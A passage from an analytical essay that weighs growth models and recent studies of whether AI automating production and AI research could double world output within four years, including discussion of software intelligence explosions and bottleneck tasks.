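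Davidson makes a similar criticism of the model, using the stricter threshold of 30% growth. The original model's median date for reaching that threshold is 2043. Lowering the model's growth rate for 2020 to 3.5%, the average of the previous two decades, moves the date to about 2075. Lowering the rate to 2%, closer to growth in the richest countries, moves the date to about 2110.

Davidson also built an alternative model that starts from recent growth. It divides history into periods in which output rose by 60% and records how much growth changed from each period to the next. It then projects growth by drawing at random from those changes, giving recent ones more weight. The report gives the median date for 30% growth as 2082 in one place and 2093 in another. The model gives a 10% chance of such growth by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

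These corrections may go too far. Roodman's model treats slow recent growth as bad luck that will soon end, while Davidson's alternative treats it as the new normal. Davidson thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Even so, an early date now requires growth to jump well above its recent rate, and the equation does not explain what would cause the jump.

### Why did growth stop accelerating?

Accelerating growth needs a feedback loop in which output increases everything that produces output. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Suppose investment doubles all four within a generation. Doubling the people, machines and skills doubles output, as if there were now two copies of the economy. Doubling technology doubles output again, because both copies can use the same ideas. Output is now 4,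 so investment in the next generation adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

For most of history, labour was part of this loop. More output meant more food, which allowed more people to survive, and more people produced more ideas. In growth economics, population was an accumulable input, like machinery. This stopped being true in the richest countries from about 1880, as families had fewer children even though they could afford more. This change, called the demographic transition, later spread to most of the world. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

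After the demographic transition, extra output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. Capital and technology could still grow with output, but Davidson finds that, under realistic assumptions, they alone cannot make growth accelerate. Ideas become harder to find, so technology improves steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing. On this account, growth in output per person should slow rather than accelerate as population growth slows.

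This explains the recent record better than Roodman's equation does. The equation contains only output, but in the theory behind it, population rises with output. We would therefore expect the equation to overestimate growth once that link broke.

The explanation has some gaps. Annual population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet output per person kept growing at about the same pace. Rising spending on research may have offset the slower population growth. Growth may instead have levelled off mainly because research became harder. Davidson thinks this is less likely, because in several growth models growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

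### Could AI restart the feedback?

If AI systems could do the work that people do, extra output could again increase the supply of labour. Companies could use that output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more goods and ideas. Davidson imagines a robot that can do any job a person can, at lower cost. Adding such robots to standard growth models usually makes growth accelerate, including in many models designed to explain steady modern growth.

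On this view, Roodman's model is a guide to what might happen after AI can replace most workers. It can't be used to predict when that will happen, because its 2047 date assumes that the feedback is already operating. Growth after that point could also be faster or slower than the model projects, since companies can build machines much faster than people can raise children, but research by AI may run into obstacles that human history does not reveal.

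Davidson's main estimate is a probability above 10% that growth exceeds 30% a year at some point this century. Davidson multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one in three that it then raises growth that much. An appendix gives a higher figure of about 30% for such growth beginning before 2100 and lasting more than ten years, along with about 8% for a smaller acceleration, 25% for growth near its recent rate and 40% for slower growth. Davidson says the 30% might have been 15% or 60% on another day.

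None of these figures is a probability for 2040. Davidson was more doubtful about the nearer date because US economic data up to 2014 showed little sign of an approaching acceleration. However, the calculation's estimates of when advanced AI will arrive were made between 2017 and 2021, so they are now old.

The economist Benjamin Jones wrote a sceptical review of Open Philanthropy's report, *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*. He agrees that growth accelerated greatly in the past. If people before 1870 had become richer at anything like modern rates, their ancestors would have been too poor to survive. But he calls 30% growth "very unlikely", without giving a probability.

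Davidson argues that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so a rise from 3% to 30% should not be ruled out. One of Jones's objections is that this ratio depends almost entirely on the starting figure. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth plausible. Growth has risen by only about three percentage points, and that figure is much more certain than the ratio.

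Davidson responds that an economist in 1600 could have used this argument to dismiss growth of 3%, and would have been wrong. Davidson also suggests counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which would rule out starting rates close to zero. The response seems a good reason not to treat the historical maximum as a limit. It is much weaker evidence that a further tenfold rise is likely, and almost no evidence of when it would happen. A four-year doubling would still require growth to rise by about 16 percentage points, several times more than any rise on record.

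Jones also points out that growth of 30% a year would make incomes roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years (more exactly, a little over 700 times), whereas US income per person is now only about 100 times the minimum needed for survival. Davidson answers that large gains need not require unfamiliar technology. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, about 100 times average world output per person. Raising everyone to that level over 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. But this calculation doesn't show how the world would produce so many houses, flights and personal services.

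A four-year doubling requires output to double only once, which is much less growth than either of them is discussing. Jones's argument about a thousandfold increase therefore does little to rule it out.

Another criticism is that these forecasts depend on fragile assumptions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls Davidson's result a "trivial consequence" of removing human labour from the equations. If output then rises even slightly less than in proportion to machinery, growth eventually slows. But Davidson and Roodman both point out that steady growth also depends on special assumptions in many models. An economy could also still double in four years before its growth slows.

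Jones's main objection also applies to a four-year doubling. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year for decades without speeding up the whole economy, because people still spend most of their money on things that computers have not made much cheaper. If AI leaves enough of those things unchanged, the labour needed to produce them would remain scarce and the old feedback would not return.

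## Could the automation of production double output in four years?

Automating production could double world output in four years, but only if the machines that replace workers can be built quickly and produce far more per dollar than today's capital. A fully automated economy with capital no more productive than today's would grow about 3% a year, much as the world does now. Automating only part of the work could also be enough, though economists disagree sharply about how much the tasks still done by people would limit output.

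### Why extra machines bring diminishing returns

Economists usually start from the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. Output Y depends on capital K (buildings, machines and software) and labour L:

Y = Z × K^α × L^(1−α).

Z is total factor productivity, or output per unit of combined labour and capital, and α is usually about a third. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26. For example, a second computer helps an office worker much less than the first.

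Capital grows by the amount the economy invests, minus the amount that wears out:

change in K = sY − δK.

Here s is the share of output saved and invested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose the world saves 25% of its output, its capital is worth three years' output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Investment then equals 8.3% of the capital stock, so capital grows by 3.3% a year. If labour and technology stay fixed, output grows by a third of that, or 1.1% a year.

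Even this growth fades, because a larger capital stock needs more replacement. Once capital reaches five times annual output, replacement uses up all the saving and growth stops, with output only 29% above its starting level. If the world saved half its income, output would still not double, levelling off after decades at 83% above its starting level.

Growth has continued in practice because technology has made workers more productive. In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put this improvement at about 2% a year in developed countries since the industrial revolution.

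### If machines could do all the work

Diminishing returns set in because extra machines have to share a fixed number of workers. If machines could do every job, each new machine would in effect bring its own labour. In the simplest version that Trammell and Korinek discuss,

Y = AK + BL.

As capital accumulates, the fixed human contribution BL becomes negligible and output is close to AK. A is the amount that a unit of capital produces in a year. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines a machine can build per year. Dividing the capital equation by K gives the growth rate:

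growth = sA − δ.

Growth no longer fades, but it need not be fast. If capital is still worth three years' output, A is one third. With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, output grows by 0.25 × 0.333 − 0.05 = 3.3% a year and doubles in 21 years.

A four-year doubling needs growth of 17.3 log points a year, so sA must be 0.223. If A is one third, the world would have to save 67% of its output. The technical paper for *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research institute Epoch AI, puts world saving at around 27%. Saving might rise, since automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, who tend to save more, but a rise to 67% seems very unlikely.

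If saving stays at 25%, A has to rise to 0.89, which means capital is worth only about 1.1 times annual output. Computer chips may need to produce even more relative to their value because they go out of date quickly. With depreciation at 20% a year, capital could be worth no more than two-thirds of annual output.

If output per dollar of capital grew by 1% a year, it would take about a century to rise from one third to 0.89. At 30% a year, roughly the long-run growth rate of computing power per dollar, it would take less than four years. The question is whether robots and the rest of the automated economy could improve anywhere near as fast as chips have.

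*GATE* starts with world output of $110 trillion, a labour force of 3.6 billion people and an exponent on labour (1 − α) of 0.65. If the existing capital stock stayed the same, doubling output would take 2.9 times as much labour, because 2.9^0.65 ≈ 2. That means adding about 6.9 billion machine workers, each as productive as an average person.

Suppose the world spent an extra $15 trillion a year on machine workers for four years, increasing total investment by about half. Each machine worker could then cost no more than about $8,700, including its share of chips and installation. A robot that did the work of four people could cost four times as much. Software that does office work might well stay within this limit, but it would be much harder to build a robot within it that can lay bricks or care for patients.

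The growth formula also assumes that new capital starts producing at once. If every machine took a year to build and install, annual growth would fall from 17.3 log points to 14.3. With a two-year delay, it would fall to 12.4, and output would take 5.6 years to double. Even with full automation, whether output doubles in four years depends on how much a dollar of AI and robot capital produces and how soon it starts producing.

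A doubling may not require full automation of every industry. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build more machines without human labour, but people are still needed to produce consumer goods and services. If a 1% increase in capital raises consumption by 0.35%, capital would have to grow by about 49 log points a year for consumption to double in four years. They treat this as a special case because consumption could not keep growing in this way if its production depended slightly more on human labour.

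### If machines could do only some of the work

Machines will probably take over some kinds of work well before others. Economists study this by dividing work into tasks and asking how far a large supply of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If T_i is the amount of task i that gets done, the combined amount of work is

T = (∫ T_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where the integral adds up all tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. The parameter ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is essential. A hospital with unlimited free paperwork still needs nurses to bathe patients, so bathing becomes a bottleneck task.

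Suppose AI makes a share b of all tasks free and unlimited. The effect on output follows in a few steps.

- At first, L workers are spread evenly over all the tasks, so T = L.
- The automated tasks then drop out of the integral, because an unlimited amount raised to a negative power is zero.
- The workers who used to do them move to the other tasks, each of which now gets L/(1 − b) workers.
- The total becomes T = [(1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ), which simplifies to L × (1 − b)^(1/ρ − 1).

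At ρ = −1, freeing 29% of tasks doubles the total, since 0.707^(−2) = 2. The table shows the share of tasks that must be freed to double the total at three values of σ from recent models. The last column adds ordinary capital, with α = 0.35 as in *GATE* and the capital stock held fixed.

| σ | ρ | Share needed if workers move | If nobody moves | If workers move but capital is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
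| 0.61 | −0.65 | 24% | 36% | 34% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 29% | 50% | 41% |
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 38% | 80% | 53% |

These shares are surprisingly low, but they rest on optimistic assumptions. AI systems need chips and electricity, so automated tasks would not be free. A displaced accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, and some could not do it at all. The formula also gives a one-time increase in output, so all the new automation would have to happen within the same four years. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would add about 13% over that period, so automation would have to multiply output by 1.78 instead of 2.

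### What happens when investment responds

In a real economy, profits from automation would pay for more automation. *GATE* models this loop. Spending on chips and AI research increases the supply of computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. Output rises, and part of the extra output is reinvested in AI. In the model, a hypothetical planner chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

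Potlogea and Ho (2025) find in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, including ρ = −0.65, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do roughly 50–70% of tasks. These results are broadly what one would expect from the table, given that investment also rises.

Epoch AI then added three obstacles to its model: AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and displaced workers never find other tasks. With all three in place, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, which doubles output in a little over six years. Growth passes 30% a year at around full automation.

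The model's weak point is investment. In its default simulation, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's $500 billion commitment to its Stargate project. Accounting for both uncertainty and the benefits that investors don't capture lowers the model's figure only to about 15% of world output. The default simulation also has world growth reaching 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

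Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap. Workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, so the potential gain from automating their work is large. But investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply, or simply be too cautious. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it could equally mean that their model leaves out something investors can see.

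*GATE* may underestimate the cost of building quickly. It assumes that adding 22% to the stock of ordinary capital in a single year costs only about 11% more than adding the same amount slowly. That seems low if every country is trying to build power stations and factories at the same time. On the other hand, *GATE* leaves out any effect of AI on general technology, which would add to growth. I therefore trust its account of how automation speeds up growth more than its estimates of when this will happen.

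*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a simulation study for the research organisation RAND, gives a much slower average path. It compares an economy with only AI tools to one that also has autonomous agents able to do people's work and copy themselves. Between 2025 and 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and 2.6 points faster in the median simulation. If normal growth is 3%, the average gain would raise it to 6.8%, and output would double in about ten years.

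The average includes some extreme cases. By 2045, growth is at least 25 percentage points faster in simulations where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much the economy invests in computing. This agrees with the simpler AK formula, in which growth depends on the productivity of capital and the saving rate.

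### A fast scenario for the United States

The most detailed recent scenarios come from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, models the US economy up to the start of 2030. Jones's model of population and ideas was discussed earlier. The paper's three scenarios are illustrations and have no probabilities attached.

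| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions for 2030* | | | |
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| *Results for 2030* | | | |
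| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth, log points | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Capital stock compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the modest scenario, the effect is hard to see in the growth figures. In the substantial scenario, growth is 5.4 log points, above the 4.7% peak of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of the work that people in office and professional jobs do today. Wages in those jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34% higher because demand increases for the work that AI cannot do.

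Even growth of 15.4 log points a year would fall short of the required 17.3. Output growing at 15.4 log points a year would double in 4.5 years, as Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* points out, and would rise 85% in four. If only the United States grew this fast while other countries grew 3% a year, world output at market exchange rates would rise by about 31% in four years.

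The scenario is still very different from business as usual, and it ends while growth is still rising, so 15.4 is not an upper limit. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In the scenario, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of US workers, and the paper stops at 2030 largely because robots could matter more after that year. Faster discovery of new ideas adds very little by 2030.

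Capital is the most doubtful part of the extreme scenario. The capital stock starts at 3.5 times GDP and grows by about two-thirds between the middle of 2026 and the start of 2030. Growing that fast while replacing depreciated capital would take investment averaging roughly three-quarters of GDP, compared with about a quarter without AI. Korinek and colleagues allow some of this investment to be financed from abroad, which makes sense for one country but is impossible for the world as a whole.

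The paper's estimate of the GDP gain in the extreme scenario depends on how much the supply of capital responds to its rental price. In the main version, a 1% rise in the price increases supply by 3%, and the gain is 32%. If supply increases by only 1%, the gain falls to 21%. If capital is available without limit at the old price, the gain is 43%.

Some economists who commented on an early draft thought the fastest scenario was a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one already understated what is visible in the data, and more than one said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

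### Why other estimates are so much lower

The best-known low estimate comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu. His 2025 paper, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that, for small changes, the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. MIT Sloan reports that Acemoglu expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. With an average saving of about 13% per task, the paper finds that total factor productivity would rise by no more than 0.66% over the decade. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the corresponding rise in GDP at 1.1–1.6% over ten years.

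Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) similarly estimates that AI will raise US GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Both estimates are far below a doubling in four years.

Acemoglu's arithmetic is sound for the technology it describes, but his assumed 5% now looks low. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14% of US tasks and does about a tenth of the work in them, with productivity gains of 35–57%. A calculation like Acemoglu's implies that AI has already raised productivity by about 0.25–0.4%, around half of his estimate for a whole decade, though the 35–57% gains are partly a guess based on trials and leading firms.

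Jones and Tonetti (2026) make a more serious case against fast growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They accept that AI could become very powerful, but argue that bottleneck tasks, which they call "weak links", would slow its effects. US machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do, but productivity growth also depended on automating more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity.

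This finding relies on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list tasks and estimate when machines took them over. ChatGPT estimated that machines already did 81% of the tasks in 2023, a share this high because the list includes work, such as threshing, that people stopped doing long ago. The paper's "share of tasks" is therefore not comparable with the one in *GATE*, which counts only today's human work. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's automation rate, the measured advantage of machines over people nearly disappears.

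Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in output per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines start improving as fast as computers have, it reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040. Output per person would rise by about 40% between 2035 and 2039 in this second scenario, well short of doubling. Incomes would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

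*weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, reports that annual growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario from a talk and a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Four years at that rate would raise output by 63%. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. That objection is plausible, since both projections are based on the speed of past automation, even though the faster one uses the speed of an industry that automated unusually fast.

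### Which assumptions separate the results?

Much of the difference comes from several moderate disagreements that multiply together. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI can affect 2.5 times as many tasks as in the modest one, people use it for three times as much of that work, and the gain per use (in logarithms) is 2.7 times as large. Together these make the direct effect on productivity 20 times as large, so small doubts about each assumption can greatly change the forecast.

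The elasticity of substitution matters most when AI becomes very good at some tasks and remains poor at others. Jones and Tonetti consider a case where AI makes all cognitive work free, and they assume this work accounts for a third of GDP, or half of all labour income. With their σ of 0.3, output rises by just under 20% if the displaced workers do nothing else, as they assume. The table also shows the result of the same equations if those workers take up the remaining human tasks and the amount of capital stays fixed.

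| σ | Gain if displaced workers stay idle | Gain if they move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 19% | 48% |
| 0.5 (Korinek and colleagues) | 50% | 100% |
| 0.61 (*GATE*) | 87% | 154% |

Making cognitive work free could therefore fall far short of doubling output or easily exceed it, depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. *GATE* takes its value from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy, which range from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates also include firms' decisions to automate more tasks when wages rise, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower, which supports the values in the other two papers. Even so, nobody has measured this elasticity well, and AI may change how firms combine tasks.

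Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also sees weak links as the main source of the disagreement. But weak links are a stronger argument against endless rapid growth than against a single doubling. Suppose people always have to do 5% of tasks and machines do the rest without limit. With σ at 0.3, output would rise to 3.6 times its starting level, even if nobody changed jobs. After that, growth would slow to the pace at which people improve at the last 5%. Output could double within four years on the way to that level if automation came fast enough.

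Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires AI to automate "the vast majority" of weak links. By 2040 that would almost certainly have to include a great deal of physical work, which none of these models handles well. *GATE* treats physical tasks like office work, as if more computing power would eventually automate both, while Anthropic's scenarios leave physical tasks to people. If capable robots remain scarce or expensive, *GATE*'s growth rates are much too high. If they become cheap by the early 2030s, even Anthropic's extreme scenario leaves out more than a third of the jobs that machines could do.

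## How much would the automation of research add?

Automating research could raise growth well above what automating production alone would achieve, because better technology makes every machine more productive. How much it would add by 2040 depends mainly on which research AI speeds up. Across the economy, new ideas accumulate slowly even when research effort multiplies, but AI software has improved about as fast as research effort has grown. AI progress could therefore accelerate on its own, possibly years before economic output does.

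### Ideas and increasing returns

Economists call ideas nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Two factories can't use the same robot at the same time, but they can both use the same improved design for robots. Suppose that output is

Y = A × F(K, L),

where A now stands for the stock of ideas and F combines capital and labour. As in Roodman's example of an accelerating economy, doubling capital, labour and ideas together quadruples output. Output then grows more than in proportion to the inputs, which economists call increasing returns.

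While L means people, extra output doesn't buy more of it. If machines can do all the work, the economy can buy K and L alike, and they merge into a single input X:

Y = A × X.

As long as research keeps raising A, each round of investment is more productive than the last. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, robots double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

Trammell and Korinek add that automating research alone might not transform growth, but automating production would under almost any standard assumptions. If people still had to do most other work, the effect on growth would depend on how many more useful ideas a much larger number of researchers could find.

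### How much research does progress take?

The usual equation for this comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones:

Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β).

Ȧ is the increase in ideas per year, L is now research effort, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. If β is above 0, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last, because researchers tend to find the easier ideas first.

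Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δL^λA^(−β). This rate stays constant only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in a steady state

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of L.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated that β is about 3 for the US economy, taking λ as 1. At that value, research effort would have to grow about 30% a year for the stock of ideas to grow 10% a year. Doubling research effort once would eventually raise the stock of ideas by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

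Korinek and colleagues use a version of this equation in their scenarios for Anthropic, with β set to 2.86. The table applies their values to a sudden increase in research effort in every field. After that, effort keeps growing at its usual rate of just under 5% a year. Ideas raise the productivity of labour, which earns 60% of income, and the amount of capital stays fixed.

| Research effort | Rise in ideas over four years | Resulting rise in output |
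|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7% | 4% |
| 3 times normal | 19% | 11% |
| 10 times normal | 49% | 27% |
| 100 times normal | 195% | 91% |

A tenfold increase in research effort would provide only about a third of the log growth needed to double GDP. A hundredfold increase would almost be enough. But a hundred times as many researchers might achieve only ten times as much if they duplicated each other's work or had to wait for the same laboratories.

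Automating research as well as production would make growth faster, but the acceleration would be slow. With today's saving rate and capital productivity, a fully automated economy would grow about 3.3% a year without new ideas. If every doubling of its machines also doubled research effort and immediately raised the stock of ideas by 26%, growth would start at about 4.4% a year and then accelerate. It would take roughly 35 years to reach the 17.3 log points a year needed to double GDP in four years.

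With a β of 3, growth would eventually explode, but not by 2040. Forecasts of a much earlier explosion rely on research into chips and AI software, where progress has been much easier to sustain. According to Bloom and colleagues, keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers therefore grew by only about 7% a year, while chip density grew by 35 log points a year, which implies a β of about 0.2.

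### When AI does the research on AI

Suppose AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do. The amount of research labour then depends on the available computing power, C, and on how efficiently AI software uses it. If A now means this efficiency,

L = CA.

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

Ȧ = δC^λA^(1+λ−β),

so efficiency grows at the rate δC^λA^(λ−β). With computing power fixed, that rate rises as A rises only if λ is greater than β. Doubling the efficiency of AI doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies research progress by 2^λ. But the next percentage improvement is 2^β times as hard to find. If λ is greater than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty and growth is hyperbolic. If λ is smaller, progress gradually slows.

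A β of 3 clearly fails this test, but AI software may pass it. The main estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, so training a model of a given ability takes a third as much computing power as it did the year before. Research effort, including computing power for experiments, has also roughly tripled each year. That puts λ/β at about 1, which is the threshold.

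*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, is more optimistic about the strength of the feedback. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so fully automated AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. In March 2025, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* estimated the chance that each type of feedback could sustain acceleration at about 50% for software alone, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for building more chips.

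Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that we can estimate only the ratio λ/β from historical growth rates, but the size of λ also matters. If λ and β are both 1, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers makes research a thousand times faster. If both are 0.3, the ratio is the same, but research becomes only about eight times faster. A sudden, huge increase in AI researchers could therefore achieve much less than we would expect from the historical ratio.

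Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case for an explosion involving the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They model several kinds of research that help one another. Better software can help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if none is strong enough alone. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this condition means that each dollar spent on running AI models must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

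In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite values, within six years. Bottleneck tasks do not prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

The 5% figure makes the result look easier to achieve than it is, because it assumes that software research is already fully automated. For that, a company would need AI that can choose research directions and judge ambiguous results as well as write code. The six years begin only once that automation is in place.

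### How short can a research cycle become?

These equations assume that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, developers must design, test and train a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that growth can't reach a singularity unless this time shrinks towards zero. If every cycle takes six months, only eight fit into four years, so the total improvement is finite however large each step is.

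Ord uses a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff to illustrate how a singularity could arise. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the cycles instead last one year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, and the model never reaches a singularity.

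In practice, improvement cycles probably cannot keep getting shorter indefinitely. A new method of making chips can take decades to develop, and a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate as machines took over research, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually level off.

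This is a good reason not to take the singularity in Davidson and colleagues' simulation literally. It is a much weaker reason to rule out a four-year doubling of output, which doesn't need infinite growth in anything. If each six-month cycle doubled the efficiency of AI software, efficiency would rise 256-fold in four years. It is harder to say how much of that improvement would reach the rest of the economy.

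### From better AI to more output

A better training method raises output only after several steps. Developers have to test it in experiments, which use scarce computing power, and then train a new model. Other companies must build products with the model and reorganise their work around them, and they may also need more equipment. A company that can design drugs ten times as fast, for example, still needs laboratories to test them and factories to make them. Building new data centres adds to GDP straight away, but the larger gains depend on these steps.

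Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI software from the broad abilities that raise output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into further software improvement, so AI research could accelerate while economic growth stays ordinary. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computing power would be enough for AI to master work whose quality no algorithm can score.

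So far, improvements in AI have had little measured effect on most businesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise their firm's output by only 0.8% over the next three years.

Even a very large improvement in software has a limited effect on output if AI can do only part of the work. On the earlier estimates, making all cognitive work free would raise output by 19% to 154%. Faster software research would bring those gains sooner, but raising output much further would also require machines that can do physical work.

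Korinek co-wrote both Davidson and colleagues' paper and the Anthropic scenarios, but the two models give very different results. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume there that AI doesn't change the share of GDP that goes to research, so when AI raises GDP by 32%, research spending also rises by 32%. With diminishing returns, that would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10%, but most of the increase would take decades.

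Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound. New ideas in their model make people more productive but do not help machines take over more tasks. Their assumptions about how capable and widely used AI will be already include any improvement in AI that comes from AI doing research, so the 0.6% covers only the benefit to technology in general. If automated research moved the economy from Anthropic's modest scenario to its extreme one, GDP in 2030 would be about 30% higher.

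The two models are therefore compatible. Davidson and colleagues include the feedback from research to better AI, which Korinek and colleagues mostly leave out. For a doubling by 2040, this feedback probably matters much more than the slow growth of ideas in general, because it could let machines do most work sooner. It could still fail to produce a doubling if AI research accelerates without producing cheap robots or other machines that the wider economy needs.

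### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research, but it is unclear whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues test this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. To raise the score by one point, algorithmic efficiency must rise by about 15 log points. If λ/β is 1, each extra point must therefore make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without more human researchers or computing power.

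For the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Recent Claude models score 16 points higher than the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when the evidence did not clearly show any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

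The comparison with 15% is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table shows the same calculation for several estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, all assuming that research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied λ/β | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
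| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But that estimate dates from 2026, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the implied λ/β. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

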